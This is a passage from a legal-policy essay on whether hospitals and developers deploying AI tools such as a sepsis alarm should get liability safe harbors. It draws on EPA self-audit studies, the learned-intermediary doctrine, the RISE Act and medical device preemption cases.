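To avoid this, Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting incident investigations whether or not a lawyer is involved, while requiring companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. A similar rule for the sepsis alarm might keep the committee's frank discussion private but give an injured patient the alarm's scores, the alerts and the error rates by group.

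### What happened when polluters could report themselves

Environmental law provides most of the statistical evidence on these questions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its Audit Policy in 1995 and revised it in 2000. The policy offers lower penalties to companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. NMFRC's *Looking for Trouble?*, a guide for metal-finishing companies, stresses that the policy is a formal statement of the agency's practice and not a law.

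Under EPA's policy, a company has to disclose a violation within 21 days of discovering it, correct it within 60 days and take steps to prevent a repeat. The policy excludes violations that someone else found first and those that seriously endanger people. If the company meets these conditions and found the violation through a systematic audit, EPA waives the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. If the company found it another way but met every other condition, EPA reduces that part by 75%. In either case, EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law.

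Many states went further by passing privilege and immunity laws. The privilege laws keep audit reports out of court, usually on condition that the company diligently corrects the violation. The immunity laws reduce or remove penalties for companies that report themselves. Environmental groups called these laws a free pass for polluters.

#### Privilege and immunity

Guerrero and Innes (2008), in *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*, compared these state laws using data on toxic emissions and inspections for each industry in each state from 1989 to 2003. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce both pollution and inspections, while sweeping immunity raised both.

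In their model, a company that doesn't audit is fined for an accident only if inspectors catch it, while a company that audits and reports itself pays a smaller fine for certain. Auditing is worthwhile only if it lowers the expected fine by at least the cost of the audit. If inspectors catch 10% of accidents and the fine is $500,000, a company that doesn't audit has an expected fine of $50,000 per accident. A $40,000 fine for self-reporters then makes an audit worthwhile if it costs up to $10,000, and still leaves a good reason to prevent accidents. Complete immunity would remove most of that reason.

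The result is the closest available test of the difference between a modest safe harbor and a generous one, and it agrees with the economics in the earlier sections. But the data describe whole industries in a state, so they can't show that the companies that audited were the ones that polluted less. The states also chose their own laws, although the comparison allows for fixed differences between them. Guerrero and Innes use a better outcome than Stafford (2005). *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* studied whether individual facilities had violated hazardous-waste law, a measure that counts a missing form the same as a serious spill.

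#### Who reports, and whether they improve

Companies seem to report themselves mainly when they expect someone to check. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to make disclosures under the Audit Policy after recent enforcement activity and when they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, by contrast, found no sign that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 others that had broken an environmental law and not used the policy. But regulators had already caught every company in the comparison group, so an effect of inspections would have been hard to detect. The companies that disclosed tended to be large, and they mostly reported paperwork violations rather than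 illegal emissions. A deployer with similar protection might readily disclose a missing notice but say nothing about the dialysis patients.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008; journal version 2011) found that facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act improved their compliance and environmental performance after disclosing violations. Regulators had shifted their attention away from these facilities, and the improvement seemed to justify that trust. In *Virtue or Else*, an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Short stressed that facilities' promises lead to better compliance only under certain conditions. Her related work with Toffel found that facilities were more likely to keep their promises under heavy regulatory surveillance and less likely to keep them if they had poor records.

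Other results are weaker. Among 178 chemical plants, those that used the Audit Policy had about the same emissions trends afterward as those that did not, and formal enforcement was the best predictor of reductions. In a later study of Michigan companies that produce hazardous waste, Stafford and two colleagues found that auditing had no significant effect on long-term compliance.

In other work, Stafford found that facilities that disclosed violations faced fewer inspections later, and that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose them. Some may therefore have disclosed small violations to reduce scrutiny of everything else. Hardly any inspectors check how a hospital's sepsis alarm performs, so an AI deployer has much less to gain than a polluter from reporting itself.

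### Protecting the record or protecting the repair

Now suppose the manual check costs $80,000 and everything else stays the same. Patients recover 10% of their losses if they cannot use the record and 40% if they can. The table gives the hospital's total cost for each choice under each kind of protection, leaving out the small cost of the test.

| Legal rule | Doesn't look | Looks but doesn't fix | Looks and fixes |
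|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $100,000 | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Privilege in every case | $100,000 | $100,000 | $110,000 |
| Privilege only after a fix | $100,000 | $400,000 | $110,000 |
| No liability after a fix | $100,000 | $400,000 | $80,000 |

An unconditional privilege makes it safe for the hospital to look for faults but gives it no reason to add the check. If the privilege requires a fix, as the lenders' privilege does, the hospital avoids looking, because it would have to pay for the check if it found a fault. This hospital will look for the fault and add the check only if doing so releases it from liability for that fault. If the check cost $50,000, either version of the privilege would also work.

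Patients as a group lose $300,000 under that release, compared with $900,000 after compensation if the hospital never looks for the fault. The release still seems harsh to a patient whom the check fails, because that patient gets nothing. The comparison also depends on the check preventing harm in practice, so a court would have to examine whether nurses carried it out, and refuse protection if the hospital had only sent them a memo. A hospital with a higher exposure might have found and fixed the fault without the release, in which case the release takes compensation from patients without making them any safer.

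The hospital also gains little by telling others about the fault, though other hospitals might gain more. Legislators could make reporting a condition of protection. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insurance for AI agents, proposes an anonymized national database of voluntary incident reports, modeled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, but an injured passenger can still sue.

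The Audit Policy likewise reduces what a company owes the government without barring suits by people the company harmed. Texas gives AI deployers a defense against state enforcement when they discover a violation through their own testing. This kind of relief can encourage disclosure by deployers that mainly fear regulators while leaving patients their claims, but it does much less for a hospital that mainly fears lawsuits from patients.

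As part of their plan for AI audits, Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbor for outside testers, not deployers. Auditors usually have far less money than the companies they examine, and a company might sue over an honest finding that hurt its share price. Auditors may therefore turn down the riskiest systems, where their work would be most useful. The safe harbor would cover good-faith audits and safety research under disclosed rules, provided testers disclosed flaws responsibly and did not misuse sensitive information. It would also stop developers from suspending researchers' accounts for legitimate testing.

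Brundage and colleagues reject blanket immunity. They would require the tester to show, in a dispute, that it met the conditions. They also say the rules should make either the developer or the auditor liable for any harm. They note that developers could offer much of this protection now by publishing permission to test and promising not to retaliate. A hospital that hires an outside evaluator could put similar promises in the contract, along with the evaluator's right to report a dangerous fault to the developer and to other hospitals.

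## The learned-intermediary doctrine and the RISE Act

The safe harbors discussed so far protect whoever does the testing. Prescription drug law has long protected the manufacturer instead, leaving the physician answerable to the patient. Courts defend this partly by arguing that a physician who is responsible will judge the product carefully. The RISE Act, the federal immunity bill for AI developers, relies on the same idea. If the idea is right, legislators could get AI tools evaluated simply by leaving deployers and their staff liable.

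### Warning the physician instead of the patient

Manufacturers normally have to warn the people who use their products. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, the manufacturer of a prescription drug or device does not have to warn the patient if it adequately warns the physician.

The learned-intermediary doctrine takes its name from *Sterling Drug, Inc. v. Cornish*, a 1966 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit. Aralen, a drug widely used for arthritis, destroys part of the retina in a small share of patients. Maxine Cornish took it for about four years and lost much of her sight as a result. In 1960 the manufacturer added this risk to the "product card" that its salespeople gave doctors, but the jury could have found that doctors did not regularly look at those cards. The company wrote to every doctor only in January 1963, the month after Cornish's treatment ended.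 The court called the doctor a learned intermediary because a doctor who knew of the danger could watch for early symptoms. It upheld an $80,000 judgment for Cornish. The company argued that her doctors should have kept up with the medical literature, but the court held that the company was liable regardless of what the doctors did if it had not made reasonable efforts to warn them.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998), an influential summary of American injury law, states the modern rule in section 6(d). The manufacturer must give health care providers reasonable warnings of foreseeable risks that they are in a position to reduce. It must warn the patient when it knows, or has reason to know, that providers will not be in that position. The rule covers only warnings, so a manufacturer can still be liable for a badly made drug, or for one so dangerous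 that no reasonable provider would prescribe it to any class of patients. It also applies only to prescription products, so it fits awkwardly with a sepsis alarm, which runs on every patient without being prescribed.

In *State of West Virginia ex rel. Johnson & Johnson Corporation v. Karl* (2007), the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia collected the five reasons courts usually give for the doctrine. Manufacturers have trouble reaching patients. Patients rely on their physicians, who choose the drug and are in the best position to explain its risks. Direct warnings might also interfere with that relationship. The court also quoted a 1978 Washington decision, *Terhune v. A. H. Robins Co.*, on the physician's duty to learn about the products he prescribes and "to exercise an independent judgment" based on his knowledge of the patient and the product.

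### When nobody weighs the risk

The doctrine does not apply when no professional makes that judgment. In March 1963 Glynn Davis, a healthy 39-year-old, took an oral polio vaccine at a mass immunization clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. Within a month he developed polio symptoms, and he remained paralyzed from the waist down. The Surgeon General had reported a risk of less than one case per million doses, mostly among adults. Wyeth, the manufacturer, had put the warning in the package insert, and its salesman had told the local medical society. But the town had no doctor, and the pharmacist who ran the clinic never read the insert.

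In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1968), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit ruled that Wyeth had not met its duty to warn. An adult's risk of catching polio naturally was also about one in a million, so Davis had a real choice, and no physician had weighed the risks for him. In such cases, the manufacturer must make sure the warning reaches the patient, by giving it directly or by obliging the purchaser to give it.

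In the next case, *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), a nurse at a Texas public health clinic gave the vaccine to a baby, Anita Reyes, who contracted polio. Wyeth tried to distinguish the case by saying it had taken no part in running the clinic and did not know how the clinic gave out the vaccine. But its own expert witness testified that the whole industry knew most people got the vaccine at mass events or county clinics. The Fifth Circuit held that Wyeth should have foreseen "assembly line" use, without the time or staff for individual medical judgment.

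In both cases, having a trained person between the manufacturer and the patient wasn't enough. A developer that sells a hospital a sepsis alarm whose alerts are mostly false also has reason to foresee that nurses will not weigh each alert carefully.

Direct advertising is a more disputed limit. *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories Inc* (1999) concerned Norplant, a contraceptive implant that Wyeth had advertised to women. The New Jersey Supreme Court held that a manufacturer that advertises directly to patients can also owe them a warning. It reasoned that drug makers, who spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising in 1998, could hardly claim they had no way to reach patients. It also cited a survey in which only a third of patients had heard from their doctors about dangerous side effects.

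American Medical News (2012) reported that most judges outside West Virginia had declined to follow New Jersey's exception for drugs advertised directly to consumers. The Texas Supreme Court unanimously refused to create such an exception in *Centocor v. Hamilton* (Meece, Phillips and Shoebotham, 2012, *Texas Supreme Court Rejects Direct-to-Consumer Exception to Learned-Intermediary Doctrine*). According to The Texas Lawbook, the patient had already talked to her physician and decided to take the drug before she saw the company's video, so the advertising had not caused her injury. The court left room for exceptions in other circumstances.

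West Virginia had gone further than New Jersey, rejecting the whole doctrine in *Karl* as outdated, largely because of advertising and the internet. Nancy Gellner had died suddenly on the third day after she started taking Propulsid, and the manufacturer argued that it only had to warn her physician. The court counted 22 states where the highest court or a statute had adopted the doctrine, fewer than commentators often claimed. Legislators overruled the decision in 2016 with SB 15, which made the doctrine a defense in the state. *The Learned Intermediary Rule*, by the law firm Reed Smith, now counts 37 states where the highest court or a statute supports the doctrine, and finds some support in all the others. Reed Smith defends manufacturers, but the doctrine is clearly the normal rule.

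### Who remains liable

The doctrine protects the manufacturer, not the physician, so a hospital that wants protection for its own use of an AI tool can't cite it as a precedent. If anything, the doctrine supports holding whoever chooses a tool for patients responsible for that choice.

In *Karl*, Gellner's estate sued both the manufacturer and her physician, Daniel Wilson. The manufacturer argued that Wilson should never have prescribed the drug to someone with her medical conditions and other medications. Wilson argued that the manufacturer's warnings had been inadequate. A developer and a hospital could have the same dispute about the sepsis alarm. The developer would point to a line about dialysis patients in its manual, and the hospital would reply that nobody could have understood it. The court in the HeartWise case already reasoned similarly about software when it relied on the developer's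 license agreement.

Another West Virginia statute does protect the professional. Under *Prescription drugs and medical devices; limiting health care providers' liability exposure*, a provider is not liable for an injury from a drug or device used according to instructions that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved, unless the provider actually knew that the product was inherently unsafe for that purpose. This is a closer precedent for a deployer safe harbor, but it does not encourage diligence. The provider qualifies by following the manufacturer's instructions, without evaluating anything, and can lose the protection by learning that the product is unsafe.

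### Does responsibility make the professional evaluate?

Making professionals responsible for a tool leads them to evaluate it only if they receive usable information about it, understand that information, form an independent judgment and are able to refuse the tool. Physicians can often do all of this with a drug, but each step is harder with AI.

Even an honest developer cannot say how the alarm performs on this hospital's own patients, which is the most useful information. Sterling's product cards at least went to the doctors who prescribed the drug, whereas developers tend to send their documentation to whoever manages the hospital's software, and the nurse sees only an alert and perhaps a score.

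Explanations do not reliably help professionals understand a bad tool. In a 2023 experiment published in *JAMA*, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge the cause of acute respiratory failure in written cases. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a reasonably good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the model also highlighted the areas of the X-ray it had relied on. Predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which diagnosed heart failure whenever a patient was obese, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. With highlighted X-rays, which should have revealed the bias, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI, and the difference between those two drops could have been due to chance.

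Experience gives physicians some protection against wrong AI suggestions, but less than the doctrine assumes. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions and made some of them wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
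|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the radiologists had judged each image independently of the suggestion, the two columns would have been about the same. Even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong.

Professionals also make the opposite mistake of relying on AI too little. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues tested 50 physicians on difficult written cases, giving half of them access to GPT-4, which newer models have long since overtaken. The physicians with access had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with ordinary references. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with ordinary references, so the physicians who had it evidently got little out of it. As AI tools improve, a physician who overrides a correct recommendation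 may look as careless as one who follows a wrong one, and it becomes less obvious that the law should require "independent judgment".

None of these participants risked a lawsuit, so the experiments did not measure how much more careful liability would make them. But even a very careful physician would miss some faults. When the sepsis alarm misses a dialysis patient, it gives no output for anyone to question. If the alarm misses eight such patients a year and 40 physicians share the work, each physician encounters a miss about once every five years. No physician would recognize a pattern at that rate, though the hospital's data team could find it in an afternoon.

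Rejecting an AI tool is also mostly the hospital's decision. A physician who distrusts a drug can prescribe another, but a nurse who distrusts an AI alarm can't remove it. She can only ignore its alerts, and if one of them turns out to be correct, a patient's lawyer may ask why she ignored it.

The claim that responsibility leads to evaluation is more convincing for the hospital than for its staff, because the hospital has the patient records, chooses the settings and can decline to renew the contract. This is a good argument for keeping some liability on deployers, but not for relying on individual professionals to catch what a developer missed.

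### When the intermediary is a company

California has a related rule for intermediaries that are businesses. *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016) concerned William Webb, a warehouseman and truck driver who handled asbestos cement pipe in the 1970s and developed a fatal cancer. Special Electric had brokered sales of crocidolite, the most toxic kind of asbestos, to Johns-Manville, which made the pipe. Special Electric argued that it did not need to warn Webb because Johns-Manville knew more about asbestos than almost anyone.

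The California Supreme Court adopted the sophisticated-intermediary doctrine but upheld the jury's verdict against Special Electric. Under the doctrine, a supplier must prove that it adequately warned the buyer, or knew that the buyer was or should have been aware of the specific danger. It must also prove that it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn the people at risk. Whether that reliance was reasonable depends on how serious the danger is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier could have warned people directly. If the product is extremely dangerous, the supplier may have to ask about the buyer's practices. According to Courthouse News, two justices would have let a supplier rely on a buyer only if the supplier knew that the buyer was actually aware of the danger.

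This rule would suit AI better than the learned-intermediary doctrine because it doesn't take the intermediary's diligence for granted. If a court applied it to the sepsis alarm, the developer would have to show why it was reasonable to expect the hospital to act on a warning about dialysis patients. Having asked for the hospital's local test results before switching the alarm on would be good evidence. A developer that knew the hospital had no data staff would lack a good argument, because the Supreme Court of California held that a supplier cannot ignore known facts suggesting that warnings won't get through. The court would also distinguish a large teaching hospital from a small rural clinic. However, the rule covers warnings rather than design, and juries usually decide its case-by-case questions, which creates the uncertainty that safe harbors are meant to remove.

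### What the RISE Act would protect

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025, or RISE Act, would apply the learned-intermediary idea to all licensed professions. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced it on June 12, 2025. It would make a developer immune from civil liability for errors by its AI product when a "learned professional" uses the product to serve a client.

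This is much broader than the drug rule. A drug manufacturer that warns physicians avoids one kind of claim, while an AI developer that qualified under the bill would avoid design claims as well. The bill would displace state law to the same extent, except for claims based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or conduct outside professional use. (Federal law already displaces some state claims over medical devices, on different grounds.)

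A learned professional is an individual with specialized training and a license who owes clients a duty of care and "exercises independent professional judgment" when using tools. Physicians and lawyers qualify. An ordinary recruiter does not, so the bill would not help Workday. An airline's chatbot would not qualify either. The phrase about independent judgment adds nothing if it only describes professionals in general, but it may matter a lot if it is a condition that must hold when the professional uses the tool. A patient could then argue, much as in *Reyes*, that a nurse working through a stream of false alerts was not exercising independent judgment and that the developer therefore has no immunity.

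Only an individual can be a learned professional under the bill, so a hospital can't be one, and a hospital that merely buys a tool gets no protection. But the bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who trains or modifies an AI product, or makes one available under their own name. Hospitals can train Epic's second sepsis model on their own records, and some hospital staff configure their own agents. A hospital where either happens could plausibly claim to be a developer and seek immunity for the tool's errors, though probably not for its physicians' separate carelessness. The bill may therefore contain an accidental safe harbor for some deployers, even though its sponsor presents it as leaving responsibility with the professional's side.

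To qualify, the developer must publish a model card and a model specification before deployment and keep both up to date. The model card describes the training data, evaluation methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior, including hidden system prompts and the guidance for people who rate its outputs during training. The developer can redact trade secrets only if they are unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. The specification would be useful for a chatbot that drafts discharge summaries, but much less so for a sepsis alarm, which may have little to disclose beyond its settings.

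The developer must also give professionals clear and conspicuous documentation of the product's known limitations, its failure modes and the uses it suits. Immunity does not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

### The developer's reason to look for failures

The bill does not require a developer to test well. The model card must describe the evaluation according to industry standards and at least as rigorously as competitors do, but a developer could rigorously describe a minimal evaluation. A developer also keeps its immunity if it is merely negligent, and one that never thought to test the alarm on dialysis patients would probably be negligent at most.

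In *Sterling*, the manufacturer was responsible for side effects it knew or should have known about, which gave it a reason to investigate. The RISE Act requires developers to document only "known" limitations, so a developer can satisfy the requirement without looking for others. Legislators could easily fix this by requiring developers to document failures that reasonable testing would have revealed.

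The developer also has 30 days to update its documents after it deploys a new version or discovers "a new and material failure mode". If it learns on March 1 that the alarm misses sepsis in dialysis patients, it has until March 31 to publish this. A patient injured on March 20 cannot sue the developer unless its conduct was reckless. A patient injured on April 20 can sue if the developer missed the deadline and the missing update caused her injury. If the developer updated its documents in time, it stays immune even if it leaves the fault in place, again unless a court finds that reckless. The deadline therefore rewards prompt disclosure of a fault but not its repair. Like other duties that begin with discovery, it also discourages developers from looking for faults.

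The Act is also unclear about which documents must be updated. The updating duty refers to documentation "as described in subsection (a)(1)", but that subsection covers only the model card and the specification. The failure documentation for professionals is covered in the next subsection, so a court would have to decide whether the deadline applies to it.

Customers could still give the developer a reason to test. Suppose a fault would cause $1,000,000 of harm, of which developers would normally pay 30% and hospitals 20%, and that finding and fixing it costs the developer $250,000. Under ordinary law, the fix saves the developer $300,000. Under the bill, it saves the developer nothing directly, and hospitals that save $200,000 won't pay $250,000 for it. But if patients who can no longer sue the developer recover its share from hospitals instead, hospitals would save $500,000 and would be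 willing to pay for the fix. Whether immunity weakens testing depends on whether the liability moves to the deployer or disappears. In states where each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, much of it could disappear. Hospitals also have to be able to tell a well-tested product from a badly tested one, which the public model cards would help them do.

### What it would do for the professional's diligence

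The sponsor argues that professionals will use AI more carefully if they have better information and remain responsible. Senator Lummis's office (2025), in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, stresses that professionals keep the duty to exercise due diligence, verify the system's outputs and stand behind their advice. It also argues that developers now face legal risk, under rules that vary from state to state, even when trained professionals use their products responsibly.

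Better documentation would probably improve diligence somewhat. A hospital told that an alarm is unreliable for dialysis patients knows where to start testing, and a physician who ignores a conspicuous warning will find it hard to defend herself. But developers would want to list every weakness they could think of, since each one strengthens their immunity and shifts blame to the user. A 90-page list of failure modes would help a busy physician little more than Sterling's cards did. The requirement that documentation be clear and conspicuous lets courts reject such a list, if they are willing to.

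Professionals also differ in how easily they can check AI output. A lawyer can check an AI-written brief by looking up every case it cites, so holding the lawyer liable for the result is a sensible way to get the brief checked. A physician can't check a single sepsis score that way, because verifying a risk score means comparing many scores with many outcomes. The bill doesn't require the developer, the hospital or the physician to do that.

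The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, advised Lummis's office during drafting and tentatively endorsed the bill. According to VentureBeat (2025), the group's policy lead, Daniel Kokotajlo, had three reservations: companies could keep their specifications secret by accepting liability, 30 days could be too long in a crisis, and companies might redact too much. These reservations concern transparency. The option to accept liability is less of a problem for diligence, because a developer that chooses it keeps its full incentive to look for faults.

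The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no cosponsors and no action since the bill's introduction. The bill was supposed to take effect on December 1, 2025, more than a year ago, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

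## What medical device law shows

The RISE Act would give developers immunity in return for publishing documents. Medical device law already gives some manufacturers immunity, but only after the FDA has examined the device in detail. This immunity works through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, including state injury claims. Courts have had to decide how much federal review a device must undergo before an injured patient loses the right to sue over its design. Legislators face much the same problem when they decide what a deployer must do to qualify for a safe harbor.

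### Two routes to the market

Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976, after patients had filed more than 500 lawsuits over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to serious infections and several deaths. The statute puts devices into three classes by risk. Bandages are in Class I, powered wheelchairs in Class II, and pacemakers and replacement heart valves in Class III.

A new Class III device normally needs premarket approval. The manufacturer submits an application, typically several thousand pages long, that includes clinical studies. The FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours reviewing it and approves the device only if it finds a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. After approval, the manufacturer needs the FDA's permission for any change that would affect either.

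Most other devices that need FDA review go through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The older device may have been cleared the same way, so after a chain of small changes, a new device can be very different from anything tested on patients. *Medical Device Dangers* (Horvath, 2026) reports that only 8% of 510(k) submissions, excluding those for laboratory tests, included clinical trial data. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices and approved 32.

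Approval is also much more expensive. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) cites a survey of 204 mostly young device companies that put the average cost at $24 million for clearance and $75 million for approval.

### Lohr and Riegel

The 1976 statute bars states from imposing any safety requirement on a device that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court has ruled on how this affects injured patients under each route.

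Lora Lohr's pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Medtronic, which had sold it under a 510(k) clearance, argued that the clearance barred her suit. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let her claims proceed. The 510(k) review, which took 20 hours on average at the time, had focused on whether the pacemaker was equivalent to older ones rather than whether it was safe, and the clearance had not required Medtronic to use a particular design.

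In 1996 Charles Riegel's doctor inflated a Medtronic balloon catheter, a device with federal premarket approval, inside a heavily calcified coronary artery. The label warned against using the catheter in such arteries and gave a maximum pressure of eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated it to ten, and it burst. In *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that premarket approval barred the claims over the catheter's design, testing and labeling. Justice Scalia reasoned that approval is itself a federal safety review of the particular device. He added that a jury sees the harm a design did to the plaintiff but not the patients who benefited from it, because they are not in court.

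A state can still award damages against the maker of an approved device if the maker broke a federal rule, because the state duty then "parallels" the federal one. A patient could argue, for example, that the catheter in his artery did not match the specifications the FDA had approved. The Riegels made a claim of this kind and lost it on other grounds. The claim must also rest on a state-law duty, since the Court held in *Buckman* (2001) that patients cannot sue a company for defrauding the FDA. Horvath finds that federal appeals courts disagree about how broad this exception is. In some regions almost every suit over an approved device fails, while in others some failure-to-warn claims may succeed.

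Justice Ginsburg, the lone dissenter in *Riegel*, would have let the manufacturer show the jury its FDA approval as evidence of due care. Most states already treated compliance with regulations as one factor among several. She also noted that the Court had not decided what happens when a defect is discovered only after approval. Most faults in an AI tool would probably appear at that stage.

### Approval, clearance or neither

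The manufacturer's good faith played no part in either ruling. Medtronic received immunity for the catheter because the FDA, which could have refused it, had studied that particular catheter and then required Medtronic to keep the approved design. The FDA had reviewed Lohr's pacemaker much less closely, and Medtronic received no immunity for it.

| | Premarket approval | 510(k) clearance | Hospital's own evaluation |
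|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | FDA | FDA | The hospital |
| What they ask | Is this device reasonably safe and effective? | Is it equivalent to an older device? | Does it work on our patients? |
| Usual evidence | Clinical studies | Comparison and bench tests | Local records |
| Can an outsider refuse? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Design claims against the manufacturer | Mostly barred | Mostly allowed | Unaffected |

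A hospital that evaluates its sepsis alarm well tests it on its own dialysis patients, which the FDA cannot do. In that respect the evaluation is better than FDA approval. But nobody outside the hospital has to read the results, and the hospital can change the alert threshold the next day. Buying the alarm because similar hospitals use it is closer to FDA clearance, since the buyer relies on whatever testing those hospitals did, if they did any.

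The hospital's evaluation most resembles the clinical study in a manufacturer's application before the FDA has reviewed it. It is not an approval or clearance, and under device law an unreviewed study gives no immunity, however good it is.

The immunity has also spread beyond the review that justified it. A manufacturer that modifies an approved device files a supplement to its original application and keeps the immunity. By July 2025, according to Horvath, the FDA had granted 1,400 original approvals, 53,165 supplements and 172,006 clearances. Fewer than 1% of the supplements were of the kind that routinely requires substantial clinical data. Original approvals therefore make up about 0.6% of the FDA's authorizations, while the immunity covers about 24%. One approved device had gone through 291 modifications. A safe harbor that kept protecting a hospital after each software update would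 likewise extend beyond the evaluation that justified it, and AI developers update their products much more often than catheter makers do.

### What protection did to innovation

Fear of liability can deprive patients of useful devices. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of jaw-joint implants, went bankrupt after its implants failed. Patients sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied the polymer for the implants. Large suppliers began to withdraw from the whole implant business because it brought them few sales relative to their total and a lot of legal risk.

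Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, measured the consequences using US medical device patents from 1985 to 1995. They compared implants with other devices, leaving out jaw and breast implants because those had caused the lawsuits. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36% relative to the other devices. It also fell among US companies relative to foreign ones, which could more easily buy polymers abroad. This suggests that the loss of suppliers caused the decline, since a general fear of implants would have hurt foreign companies too. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall noticeably.

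Congress responded with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, which exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting recovered gradually, four to five years later. Galasso and Luo present the recovery only as an illustration, because they did not estimate the Act's effect precisely. They put the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but that figure does not subtract the injuries those devices might have caused.

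This Act gives little support for protecting AI deployers, because it protected companies that sold a raw material and had no role in testing the finished implant. A hospital, by contrast, chooses the sepsis alarm, sets its threshold and holds the records that would reveal its faults. The closer equivalent of DuPont is a company that rents computing power to the alarm's developer.

In earlier research, Galasso and Luo found that medical device patenting fell significantly in states that reduced physicians' exposure to malpractice suits. They explain that physicians who fear lawsuits want technology that prevents injuries, so protecting physicians can weaken demand for it. Hospitals use AI much as physicians use devices, so protecting hospitals could likewise weaken demand for safer models and reduce what developers spend on them.

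*Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael, 2020) studies immunity directly by comparing approvals in high-risk and low-risk product categories before and after *Riegel*. Approvals in the high-risk categories rose relative to the low-risk ones, as one would expect if manufacturers responded to the new immunity. Physicians also changed how they treated patients with devices, which is consistent with liability shifting from manufacturers to physicians.

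A rise in approvals is hard to interpret. Manufacturers may have developed riskier devices because patients could no longer sue over them. Or they may have put more devices through the full review to get the immunity, which is what a strict safe harbor is meant to encourage. Neither approvals nor treatment patterns show whether fewer patients were hurt.

### What protection did to safety

Rogers has better evidence on injuries, from cases where the FDA moved an established type of device into a lower class. In the 1990s, the manufacturer of a Class II device could often use its FDA clearance as a defense in court. When the FDA moved the device to Class I, the manufacturer lost that defense but no longer had to go through the FDA's review. Rogers therefore observed what happened when a safe harbor and the checks attached to it ended at the same time.

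Severe adverse events fell significantly after these moves, compared with similar devices whose class had not changed. The text of new patents also showed more attention to safety. The improvement was mainly among larger companies, which cannot easily escape a big judgment through bankruptcy. In a later round, when manufacturers no longer had the defense to lose, moving devices to Class I had no detectable effect on safety. Both patterns suggest that exposure to lawsuits made the larger companies more careful.

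Moving devices from Class III to Class II did much more for innovation. Patent filings and FDA submissions rose by 140% to 315%, and the increase in serious adverse events was not statistically significant. The economist Matthew Fiedler calls the adverse-event results for these moves mixed and somewhat noisy in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*. He also puts the increase in patents at about 15 a year for each type of device, from a base of eight.

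The devices that moved to Class I were simple and familiar, such as ventilator tubing, and the FDA had chosen many of them because they had few reported problems. Rogers allowed for this by comparing them with devices that had similar records. A nurse notices when tubing fails, but probably nobody notices when the sepsis alarm stays silent for a dialysis patient, so the threat of a lawsuit may do less to improve the alarm. Still, this is the best available evidence on how losing a safe harbor affected injuries, and it does not support the claim that manufacturers needed the protection to be careful.

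Horvath worries more about what manufacturers never find out. The clinical study needed for an approval takes an average of 57 months and costs $31 million, and a bad result can ruin a product. Companies therefore have good commercial reasons not to investigate unless the FDA or the courts push them to. Horvath finds that over the past 25 years courts have increasingly shielded device makers from strict liability, even where no federal law required it. They have done so by extending a 1965 legal commentary that used the rabies vaccine as its main example of a useful but unavoidably dangerous product.

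### The hospital as a user

This immunity covers the manufacturer, not the hospital. *Riegel* protected Medtronic, but a patient in Riegel's position could still sue a doctor for ignoring the label.

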